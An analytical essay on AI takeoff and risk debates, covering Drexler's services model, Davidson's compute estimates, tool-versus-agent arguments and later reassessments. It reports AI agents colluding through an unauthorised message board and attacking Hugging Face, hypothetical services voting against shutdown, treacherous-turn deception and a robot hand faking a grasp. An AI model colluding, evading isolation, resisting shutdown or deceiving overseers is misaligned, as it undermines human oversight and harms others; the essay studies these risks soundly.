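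The later restrictions, in August, disrupted research much less overall. They applied to Astra, a class of OpenAI's most capable models, whose share of the relevant computing fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. Drexler was partly right that oversight need not stop research, but in this case research continued because effort moved away from the models that most needed oversight.

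### A prepared world

If services come first, the first dangerous agent will appear in a world that already has superintelligent advice and security. In most takeover stories, people face such an agent without comparable AI on their side. Drexler argues that having these services changes what the agent can achieve, because Bostrom defines an AI's "superpowers" relative to everyone else's abilities. An AI has a hacking superpower, for instance, only if it substantially exceeds the combined hacking ability of the rest of civilisation. Drexler uses "supercapabilities" for abilities that are enormous by present standards. An agent could have supercapabilities and still lose to defenders who also have them.

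Drexler outlines how a civilisation could prepare for a hostile agent. AI systems would first compete as attackers and defenders in simulations designed to favour the attackers. The defenders would then put the best defences in place before any threat appeared, using far more resources than an attacker could have. Surveillance would establish how great the physical capabilities of anyone who might be untrustworthy could be, and security forces would act if that upper limit became dangerously high. The defences would not depend on giving the hostile agent good values.

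Drexler prefers this to building one benevolent AI to run the world. People would not agree on the values it should have, and powerful states would probably attack a project that was about to take control.

The plan assumes that nobody opposes the preparation, and Drexler says he is setting aside the political questions, which are very large. Somebody would have to run the surveillance, and rival states would have to accept security systems that could also be used against them. The plan also requires enough time between the arrival of capable services and the arrival of a capable agent. Drexler warns that the same services could build the agent, so a reckless or secretive group might finish one while everybody else was still negotiating about defences.

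Drexler also offers a way out for developers who have ignored all of this and are about to create an opaque system they can't trust. They would return to earlier saved versions and have many different systems compete to write the most compact program that can learn a wide range of tasks, which he calls a learning kernel. Its score would depend heavily on the length of its code, so it would have no room for facts about geography or history, or for a plan against its makers. It wouldn't need such content to learn a task. For example, a program can learn to play Go without any information that Go is a game.

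The proposal addresses what the untrusted system might hide in the program, but it does much less about what the program learns later. Translation and strategic planning still require training on information about people, and a learning program with nothing hidden in it could pick up bad goals during that training. The code that trains today's language models is already tiny compared with the models themselves, and most worries about those models concern the result of training.

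### Ordinary dangers, arriving sooner

Much of *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that dangerous agents are optional, which can make the book seem more reassuring than it is. Drexler thought conventional risks such as criminal use, destabilising weapons and economic disruption would arrive "more swiftly than expected", perhaps in more acute forms. If progress needs no breakthrough in building minds, nobody can count on a long wait for one to delay it. He thought extreme risks were relatively avoidable but could also arise sooner.

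AI services can also help people who want to do harm. A translation service works as well for a fraudster as for a doctor, and someone who could not design a weapon might order the design in parts. Drexler wrote that his model makes the problem of what AI systems might choose to do look fairly tractable, and draws attention to what people will choose to do with them. He hoped that advanced services would also help to detect and stop people who misuse them, but left the policies to others.

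Some harmful services would be popular. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a plan that is worth V if the client follows it, and the client follows it with probability p. If developers train the adviser to maximise p × V, it can raise its score by manipulating the client. Drexler recommends training it to maximise V alone, so that persuasion doesn't raise its score, but he notes that in a competitive market the most appealing adviser may beat the most honest one.

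At least one conventional risk has arrived well before comprehensive AI services. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's safety framework. OpenAI's agents still needed people to guide much of their research then.

### Tom Davidson's estimate of the feedback

Drexler described the feedback loop but did not estimate its strength. Davidson did so in a long report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, in 2023. He measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used to train a model with the quality of the software:

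Effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. He considered anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. He then calculated how long it would take to cross this gap, with and without help from AI.

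| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, human investment only | 8 |
| Detailed model, human investment only | about 12 |
| Detailed model with AI automation | about 5 |
| Median across thousands of possible inputs | about 3 |

Comparing the second and third rows shows the effect of Drexler's mechanism alone. Partial automation of research and the wider economy cuts the time by more than half, even though no system in the model improves itself. Davidson notes that full automation could come from one general AI or from many narrow ones working together, and that his model fits the narrow ones better. The results are very uncertain. The transition took less than about ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12 years in another tenth.

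Davidson expected the step from full automation to superintelligence to take less than a year. A sample problem that Astral Codex Ten reproduces shows why it might be so quick. If 20,000 researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose that by the time AI matches human researchers, a doubling is 100 times harder and takes four million researcher-years. A tenth of the computing capacity that trained such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it. They would finish the next doubling in about two weeks, which the example rounds up to a month.

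Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of software quality lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and that each doubling needs m times as much work as the one before. Then:

Time for next doubling = time for last doubling × m/2

If m is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a month, the next takes about three weeks, and all the doublings together take four months, unless physical limits intervene. If m is 2, every doubling takes a month. If m is 3, progress slows down even though machines do all the research. Bostrom also weighed effort against difficulty, but for a single mind instead of an entire research workforce.

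The calculation also assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without waiting for anything. In practice they need chips and long training runs. Davidson represents such bottlenecks with a number, ρ, which economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another. He sets it at −0.5, a value from comparable parts of the economy. In a simplified version of the formula, machines do a share a of research tasks with unlimited speed and people do the rest at their old pace. Research output can then rise by at most:

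(1 − a)^(1/ρ) = 1 / (1 − a)²

Automating half the tasks multiplies output by at most four, and by about 2.3 if only ten times as much work is done on the automated half. Automating 90% of tasks allows a hundredfold increase. Automation therefore matters early, as Drexler expected, but most of the acceleration comes when very few human tasks remain.

None of this rules out a sudden leap, because Davidson assumes that AI improves continuously with research effort. His model also can't predict when an AI will be able to deceive people. It supports Drexler's view that research automation is enough for a very fast takeoff, but provides little evidence about whether services would arrive in time to contain an agent.

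### What OpenAI and Google reported in 2026

Drexler suggested watching the automation of AI research as an early sign of faster progress, and companies have begun to publish figures on it. In September, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the humans. These hours measure effort and can include many spent on failed work.

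OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments, but still very little high-level planning. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with technical problems reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. This is close to the piecemeal automation Drexler described, except that general-purpose coding agents do many of the jobs he expected specialised systems to do.

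The agents' abilities are very uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October they completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. They needed more help on longer tasks. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

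It is harder to say whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. The company expected overall progress to lag behind measures like experiments per researcher because the tasks still done by people would become bottlenecks, as they do in Davidson's model.

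Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found that the company's internal capability index was rising at a steady rate, with no significant acceleration. AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

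A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was referring to AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. This is the kind of recursive improvement Drexler described, although people once used the term "recursive self-improvement" for the kind Bostrom described.

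The two statements from Google can both be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI might be contributing a great deal and only keeping progress on its old trend. A steady index therefore can't show whether AI is contributing a great deal or very little. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is better evidence of a speed-up, though it concerns one company and more computing power could explain part of it.

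Drexler described the takeoff as "managed" in his slides, but the companies are less sure that they can manage it than that they can automate AI research. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach fully automated AI research safely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory.

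## Whether a collection of AI services would act as one agent

Drexler's model replaces one powerful agent with many limited services. This makes the world safer only if the services don't end up pursuing goals together, as a single agent would. Some critics doubted this on economic grounds, arguing that customers would pay more for an agent than for a tool. Others based their doubts on theorems about rational choice. The economic dispute began before Drexler's report, with an argument about Google Maps.

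### Tools and agents, 2012 to 2016

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky did his research. In one part, which a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the user can follow, adjust or ignore. The program has no goal that it could advance by tricking the user.

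Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by the last step of the program. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. Programmers can separate the calculation from the last step in nearly all software, so Karnofsky thought people should picture general AI as a tool by default. He added that such a tool might help so much with AI safety that it would make earlier safety work unnecessary. Yudkowsky replied that the tool would be far from trivial to build, and that general AI would not obviously take this form.

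Bostrom discussed the tool AI proposal in *Superintelligence*, along with the related idea of an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) summarises his view that oracles are fairly easy to confine and that people can easily check some kinds of answer. But an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions or try to make the world simpler to predict, and its owners could misuse it. Bostrom also worried that a tool looking for the best plan has to search through many plans, and that a sufficiently capable search will find some that nobody intended. The user is supposed to catch these, but people check a tool less carefully the more they trust it.

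Gwern added that tools would lose to agents in the market. If an AI takes 60 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check the result, skipping the check makes the process about 17% faster. If a better AI does the job in one minute, skipping the check makes the process eleven times as fast. As the AI improves, the person slows the process by a larger proportion and may also contribute less. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made errors, such as clicking on the wrong square.

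Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always limit itself to giving answers. It can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and what experiment to run next. Medical trials that adapt to early results can often use a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would need, and Gwern expected similar gains in efficiency throughout AI.

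In the argument about intelligence, Gwern uses the word "agent" very broadly. Many of the examples are choices inside a computation, such as attention, a mechanism that lets a neural network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Attention greatly improved machine translation, but picking out the right words in a sentence doesn't give a program aims in the world. The economic argument is stronger, because customers often want things done in the world. Gwern's example is that people want to arrive without driving, rather than get good advice about a route.

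### Rational services and an irrational group

Drexler's reply to the mathematical worry starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices between gambles meet certain conditions of consistency, then there is some way of assigning a number u, called a utility, to every outcome so that the agent always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility:

Expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

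Here p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. Drexler points out that a system meets the conditions trivially if it never acts, or if it acts only once and so has no second choice that could conflict with the first. A translation program can use an enormous amount of knowledge and still be rational only in this trivial sense.

In informal discussions, AI safety researchers had often assumed that a system made up of rational agents must behave like one rational agent. Drexler calls the case for this extraordinarily weak, since there is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one. A voting cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, shows the problem. Suppose three AI services vote by majority on how to use some spare computers, and they rank three options as follows.

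| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | z |
| B | y | z | x |
| C | z | x | y |

Services A, B and C each have a utility function, for example 2 for the service's first choice, 1 for its second and 0 for its third. A and C prefer x to y, so x beats y by two votes to one. A and B prefer y to z, and B and C prefer z to x. No utility function can describe the majority's choices, because it would have to satisfy u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x), which would make u(x) greater than itself.

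The group could still be dangerous if the services agreed only about being switched off, which is the one point that matters to the operators. If there is a fourth option, in which the operators switch all three services off, and every service ranks it last, majority voting still produces a cycle among x, y and z, but the services vote unanimously against being switched off.

A coordinator could also control the group by choosing the order of votes. If it first puts x against y, x wins and then loses to z. If it first puts y against z, y wins and then loses to x. The option saved for last wins, so one member with its own goal can steer the group even when the group has no consistent goal.

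The group won't necessarily stay inconsistent either. If it has x, a majority would pay a small fee to swap x for z, another to swap z for y, and a third to get x back. This leaves all three services worse off, so they have a reason to agree on a better rule. They might add up their scores for each option. Each option then totals 3, so the group is indifferent between them and never pays for a swap. A group that follows this rule maximises a utility function. Rational services therefore don't have to form a rational whole, but they may do so if they can negotiate.

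Drexler therefore relies on preventing negotiation. He notes that a program that computes a fixed function, such as turning one text into another, can't bargain or adjust its behaviour to suit another program's purposes. Developers can also have some services propose plans and others compete to find the flaws. A client can then ask one service about another's proposal, which would be impossible if they were one agent. He thinks collusion is fragile and easy for designers to disrupt.

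He still considered the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour "a real concern", because evolution had produced powerful agents from much simpler creatures. He also expected harmful interactions among services to be routine, which would give researchers plenty of practice in handling them.

### Whether intelligence implies goals

Yudkowsky had argued that a sufficiently optimised agent would look coherent to people, because it could notice and fix any inconsistency that they could notice and exploit. Such an agent would look as if it were maximising expected utility. Many people concluded that any superintelligence would relentlessly pursue some goal. If that were correct, even Drexler's translator would become dangerous once it was intelligent enough.

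Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Take any system at all, and let h be everything that has happened to it so far and a the action it might take next. Define its utility like this:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Over 100 steps, the system's actual behaviour scores 100 on U, and any other behaviour scores less. The system therefore maximises U whatever it does. Shah gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches, which counts as a utility maximiser and can't be exploited, but isn't trying to achieve anything.

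The same construction works for the three voting services. No utility function over x, y and z describes their majority choices, but a function over the whole history of choices can, by giving the highest utility to cycling through the three options. Whether a group of services "has a utility function" therefore depends on what the function is allowed to cover, and on the broadest reading everything has one. Karnofsky had already said in 2012 that one could fit a utility function to the actions of Google Maps, as to any set of actions.

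Shah rejected the claim that intelligence alone implies goals, but not the separate claim that people are especially likely to build AI with goals. He has written that he thinks people probably will build goal-directed agents. He also thought that a system with an explicit utility function written into it would usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be fairly simple. His argument therefore rebuts a supposed proof that services must turn into agents, but leaves open how likely they are to do so.

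In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, judged Shah broadly correct but thought the issue more complicated than Shah had made it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a weaker version of the old view, in which coherence pushes AI towards having goals without guaranteeing them. The voting services illustrate how such a push could work, since they have a reason to become more consistent if they care at all about the fees they are losing.

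Training is a more direct source of goals. When developers use reinforcement learning, they score a system on results, such as whether the software it writes passes its tests. A system that twitches or runs in circles gets a low score, and training changes it until it gets things done. Shah later wrote that he had originally doubted that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would lead to general AI. He came to think this more likely, and so became more inclined to expect powerful AI to be goal-directed. This kind of training is likely to make a system pursue a task competently. It is much less clear that it gives the system goals that outlast the task, because a score that depends only on whether one program passes its tests gives the system no obvious reason to pursue anything beyond that program.

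### Ngo's objections to the services model

Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after talking with Drexler several times. He was sympathetic to an important part of Drexler's model, the idea that AI services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system better than people at nearly everything. A deep learning system might, for instance, learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. Ngo disagreed with Drexler mainly about later, more powerful systems.

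He saw a dilemma for developers, because making each service powerful makes it harder to be sure that any one of them is safe, while keeping each service weak makes it harder to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Many tasks don't divide neatly into services. Ngo used his own essay as an example. He wrote it from an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that wrote essays. He allowed that an advanced AI might have separate modules, but if people had to specify or even understand what each module did, the result would lose to systems that learned their own internal structure. Systems trained as a whole were already beating hand-designed ones in 2019. If any useful piece of computation counted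 as a "service", each lobe of a human brain would be one, and calling a brain a collection of services would not make it safer.

Efficiency is another reason to build unified systems. People use mostly the same mental faculties for everything they do, and if a hundred services all need similar faculties, building them once would probably take less work. A combined system would save even more work if it could pick up a new task as quickly as a person does, without retraining. Ngo thought such a system would no longer be a service in any useful sense.

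Ngo also worried about the system that coordinates the others. Suppose that each service is limited, but someone trains an overseer to combine them for whatever task comes up. The overseer would need to understand the world broadly and carry out complicated plans, however long they take. If it has goals of its own, it can use all the other services to pursue them. In the voting example, the coordinator needed only to choose the order of the votes. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of limited services too, which again raises the question of whether such a design could compete.

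Finally, Ngo expected businesses to remove people from decision-making. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy that one AI recommends or on the way another AI carries it out. The AI systems might then merge into a single system that makes all the decisions and has an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

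But Drexler thought that competition gave people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. People give up control of tactical decisions when a system, such as a trading program or a guided missile, has to react faster than a person can. In strategic decisions, quality usually matters more than speed. AI systems can offer a company several strategies, and the directors can spend an afternoon choosing one.

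This answers Gwern's point about speed when decisions come up a few times a year. It is less convincing when a long project requires hundreds of medium-sized decisions and the work would have to wait while a person considered each one. It also assumes that the directors can still tell a good strategy from a bad one.

Ngo expected unified agents to overtake AI services eventually, even if services came first, because the agents would be structured more efficiently and would work harder to improve themselves. He didn't want to rely on worldwide coordination to stop people from building such agents. He valued the services model more as a research agenda than as a forecast. Shah published a summary of Drexler's report that month. Ngo wrote his comments before reading it, but he broadly agreed with most of Shah's points.

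### Alexander's review

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) is more favourable to Drexler and compares AI with machinery. A human body can run, lift and fight, but the car, the crane and the gun are three different machines, because engineers don't have to fit everything into one body as evolution did. Alexander thought the same would probably be true of intelligence, and that nobody could ask a service that ran presidential campaigns to design a rocket.

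Alexander still had doubts. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, requires general common sense, because there are few past cases to learn from. Drexler replied that a system with broad knowledge could still be a service, but Alexander wasn't sure. He also thought agents might be easier to train than services. If developers let AI systems teach themselves in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself, the process would resemble evolution and might produce drives like those of evolved creatures. Thinking well might also require a kind of agency, since people constantly decide what to look at, which book to read and whom to ask. Gwern had made much the same point about intelligence.

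Alexander expected that there would be pressure to build agents because they are more effective. He knew that Drexler disagreed but could not understand why, and he reached no firm conclusion.

When Alexander asked his readers where Drexler's ideas had come up before, many mentioned Hanson, who had argued for an ecosystem of many AIs but had paid less attention to the difference between services and agents. Others mentioned Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI. Alexander concluded that the two ideas together "more or less" made up Drexler's thesis, apart from some polish. This is fair about where the idea of many limited systems came from, but it leaves out Drexler's account of how automated research could produce a fast takeoff without a self-improving agent. Hanson hadn't expected a fast takeoff, and Karnofsky's proposal was about how a finished system should behave.

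### General-purpose models and long-running agents

A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023, Drexler thought his abstract model had fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out very differently from anything he had expected. One language model could provide many of the services for which he had imagined specialised systems.

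He argued that this generality was compatible with his model, because developers can adapt a general system to a particular role with extra training or written instructions. Customers who buy a translation or a piece of code care little whether the same model produces both. This is true, but it supports a weaker claim than the one he made in 2019, when he expected optimisation to remove abilities that a task didn't need and wrote that an efficient translator would never plan a vehicle's path. Ngo's argument that it is more efficient to build shared faculties once has held up much better.

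Drexler had also argued that a unitary agent would have to cram enormous complexity into one system. He now conceded that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents seemed easier to build than he had believed. He still saw no persuasive argument that general agents were worth the extra risk.

Drexler also identified a danger that has little to do with theorems about rationality. Language models learn from human writing to imitate all kinds of people, so a model could act like a power-hungry AI whether or not that was rational for it. By the same reasoning, a model can be highly capable and have no stable goal until a prompt gives it one. He still thought the main threat was people misusing AI.

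*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) compared the forecasts of 2012 and 2016 with the technology of the time. It credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, which then mostly answered questions and left its users to act. But it found that Gwern's prediction was winning, because companies were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. By 2026 the best models could finish long software tasks, which supports that judgement. In Karnofsky's terms, developers have changed the last step from describing an action to carrying it out.

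A commenter on the 2023 post argued that the new agents don't fit the older fears very well either. AI safety researchers used to illustrate those fears with the enchanted broom that fills a cauldron for Mickey Mouse. A program that maximised the probability of a full cauldron would keep pouring water to raise that probability further, and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. The commenter expected a robot controlled by a language model to use common sense about what the person wanted, fill the cauldron, and stop when asked. Another commenter attributed this to training on human language, which teaches a model that "fill the cauldron" is a limited request. Deception and the pursuit of power remained possible, but the original story was about how hard it is to give a general system any sensible goal.

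AI in 2026 therefore has features of both models.

| Aspect | Closer to services | Closer to a unitary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Range of work | Users order separate, limited jobs | One model can do nearly all of them |
| Duration | Most jobs end once the user has a result | Some agents pursue one aim for many hours |
| Learning | Developers train a model centrally and release fixed versions | An agent keeps notes and changes its plan as it works |
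| Organisation | Several companies sell competing models | Teams of agents divide up a shared aim |
| Human control | People choose the jobs and correct the results | Agents choose most of the steps in between |

The features in the middle column mostly concern how companies sell and update AI, and those in the right-hand column concern how it behaves during a job. Drexler was right that very capable AI could reach the market as something people hire for a task, but he was less successful in predicting what kind of system they would hire. A model that works for a day on one aim, choosing its own steps, is a fairly good example of an agent, even if it then stops. So far these agents have mostly had goals that people gave them, which is a major difference from the agent in Bostrom's argument.

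TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, despite measures to isolate them, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents worked together towards goals that none of them could have achieved alone.

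This is strong evidence against the idea that developers can easily prevent collusion. Like the three services that vote against being switched off, the agents needed only enough agreement to act together, not a single utility function. About 500 of those on the message board apparently took no part in the attack. Drexler had predicted that unwanted interactions among services would be common, and researchers were able to study this one afterwards. But his main safeguard depended on services being unable to negotiate. A language model computes a fixed function from one text to another, but agents that can read and reply to one another's messages can still negotiate, because each message becomes part of the next agent's input.

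## The published reassessments of the classic risk arguments, 2018 to 2020

Christiano, Hanson and Drexler had each attacked a different part of Bostrom's argument. Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers asked how much of the case for worrying about AI would remain if these critics were right. The answer mattered because people were changing careers and giving away large sums partly because of *Superintelligence*.

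### Importance without leverage

In a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, began with an argument that many in the movement found intuitive (Garfinkel, 2018). The long-run future matters most, technology will change it, and AI will probably change it more than other technologies, so people should work on AI. Garfinkel found the premises plausible but thought the conclusion didn't follow, because people also need leverage, meaning a choice that could go either way and whose effects they can foresee and expect to last. Garfinkel's example was an Englishman in 1780 who could have foreseen that industry would transform the world but still had no way to make today's world better.

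How much anyone can influence the outcome depends partly on the speed of takeoff. If machines take over the world's decisions over a thousand years, nobody alive today can do much about how it happens. But a participant in Garfinkel's *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a 2020 online question session, pointed out that if one system outgrows the rest of the world, whoever shaped it has enormous influence. Gradual progress makes a catastrophe less likely, but it also weakens the case that any one person can prevent it.

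Garfinkel then considered three more specific worries. AI might lead to war between great powers, but few people had studied this, and even a fairly large war might not affect the distant future. AI might also make some bad decision permanent, though it is hard to find human choices, apart from the major religions, that have lasted many centuries. The third worry was an accident with a very capable system. Nearly all the detailed writing about this came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and it usually described a single system that leaps far beyond everyone else in ability and then pursues a badly chosen goal. Garfinkel referred his audience to Grace and Christiano for reasons to doubt such a leap.

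He concluded that the published arguments were not decisive. He still rated work on AI well above most other ways of improving the future, partly because fewer than a hundred people were working on its long-term risks. He also warned against "justification drift", in which a community stays as interested in AI as ever while its reasons change. This had happened to him to some extent, since he had first worried mainly about accidents and now gave relatively more weight to war and instability.

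### Six reasons for one conclusion

Ngo noticed a similar variety of reasons among people at an AI conference in early 2019. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Ngo lists six arguments without necessarily endorsing them.

| Argument | What goes wrong | Does it need a sudden jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous maximisers | A superintelligence pursues a flawed goal and seizes control | Yes, or people could correct the goal in time |
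| Target loading | Training produces goals the designers didn't intend, even if they knew exactly what they wanted | No, though a jump would leave less time to notice |
| Prosaic alignment | AIs built with familiar methods come to run the economy, and competition punishes anyone who slows down to align them | No |
| Human safety | People's own values break down when AI gives them vast power for a very long time | No |
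| Misuse and vulnerabilities | People use AI to build weapons, attack infrastructure or keep a dictatorship in power | No |
| Large impacts | AI transforms the world or surpasses people, and nobody knows how to steer the result | No |

Ngo's descriptions make it fairly clear that only one of the arguments needs a sudden jump in capability, though he didn't sort them that way himself. The argument about maximisers, which he identifies as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's original thesis, depends on an AI becoming too strong to correct before anyone notices the mistake.

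He calls the arguments distinct because a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest. But they aren't six independent pieces of evidence, because most of them grew out of the argument about maximisers, and the top three in the table all assume that it is hard to give a machine the goals its designers want. If that assumption is false, all three are weaker.

Ngo took the growing number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality, because people attached to a conclusion tend to find new reasons for it. But he also imagined a movement against nuclear weapons in the 1930s. The danger would have been just as real if some members feared deliberate use and others feared an accident, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability.

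People who were there at the time disagreed about whether the reasons had really changed. Garfinkel remembered that a few years before 2020, many effective altruists had expected AI to emerge suddenly and soon, and had thought all the existing criticisms weak. He didn't think new evidence could fully explain the change, since somebody could have written Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* in the mid-2000s. Another participant in the question session remembered that the main later views were already recognisable in 2016, and thought the balance had shifted more because new people arrived than because people changed their minds. If that is right, the variety of reasons is less suspicious, because different people had held different ones for years. Wei Dai likewise objected that he and others had noticed problems with the classic arguments long before Garfinkel's critique. But at least one other participant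 remembered the period as Garfinkel did, and both sides were relying only on memory.

### What depends on a sudden jump

Tom Adamczewski, who had also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, analysed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). He noted that Bostrom locates the danger in AI whose goals differ from ours, assumes a discontinuity in AI capabilities, and concludes that an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) is likely. He argued that the discontinuity supports three separate steps toward this conclusion: the decisive strategic advantage, the failure of trial and error, and the treacherous turn.

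To gain a decisive strategic advantage, an AI has to be much stronger than the next-best AI, not just stronger than people. If ability rises gradually across the whole industry, the next-best AI is never far behind. This step in the argument therefore requires something that stops rivals from catching up, but it doesn't have to be a discontinuity. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading project keeps its ideas secret, and although its lead shrinks from a year to six months, progress is by then so fast that six months might be enough.

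Engineers make most technologies safe by trial and error. They build something, watch it fail in a way that people can survive, and fix it. A discontinuity in AI progress would prevent this, because the first serious failure could come from a system that is already too powerful to stop. If progress is gradual, developers should meet milder versions of the same problem in weaker systems.

But a takeoff can be too short for trial and error even if it is perfectly smooth. If it lasts three years and developers need six months to notice a problem, find a solution and put it into use, they get six attempts. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons recently have, the newest systems are about three times as capable by the time each solution is ready. The solution then has to work on systems that its designers never tested.

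Readers of the forum copy of Adamczewski's summary raised related doubts. One was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but less sure about anything shorter. This reader could imagine decades of worsening accidents in which some countries banned the research while others sped it up, hoping that smarter systems would help solve the problem. Another reader, who was drafting a summary for a newsletter, pointed out that people might see the problem early and keep using the system anyway, because the problem was hard to fix and the system was still useful. Gradual progress makes trial and error possible, but it doesn't guarantee that people will learn quickly enough or act on what they learn.

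The treacherous turn depends on a discontinuity in a different way. If AI improves gradually, there should be a period when some systems want to deceive their developers but aren't yet good at it. Garfinkel developed this point in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). His example of early deception was a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. Howie Lempel suggested that an AI might not lie until it was confident of getting away with it. Garfinkel replied that if there were many such systems and they succeeded 90% of the time, people would still catch some, and added that children lie a lot while they are still bad at it.

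The reply is easy to put into numbers. If n systems each try to deceive their developers, and each attempt fails with probability q, then:

Chance that at least one attempt fails = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 50 systems each have a 10% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails and gives the others away is 99.5%. If every system waits until its chance of failure is one in a million, that figure falls to 0.005%. Garfinkel's reply therefore assumes that AIs will start trying to deceive people before they can judge their own chances well. The robot hand is weak evidence for this, because it was not aware of deceiving anyone and training had rewarded whatever looked right on camera. A treacherous turn could still happen under gradual progress if the ability to judge when to wait develops early.

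The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in 2026 partly supports Garfinkel's view, because people learned of the agents' misbehaviour while such agents were still far from being able to take over the world. But people learned of it only after hundreds of agents had joined in.

If all three steps fail, other dangers remain. Adamczewski noted that Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a discontinuity but still worried about AI goals. In their version, somewhat misaligned AIs spread through the economy until human values no longer have much influence on the future. The danger comes from the gap between AIs and people, which can grow large even while every AI has close rivals. Adamczewski also listed misuse, war between great powers and competition that erodes human values. He thought these risks did not depend much on a discontinuity but were rarely existential in scale. The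 reader who drafted the newsletter summary added that they might apply to any important technology.

Adamczewski observed that writers had generally set out these newer arguments in less detail than the old one, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated a given person. His account leaves out the common position that a discontinuity is fairly unlikely but still the main thing to prepare for, because the result would be so bad. People who hold this position conclude only that catastrophe is likely enough to justify the work, not that it is likely.

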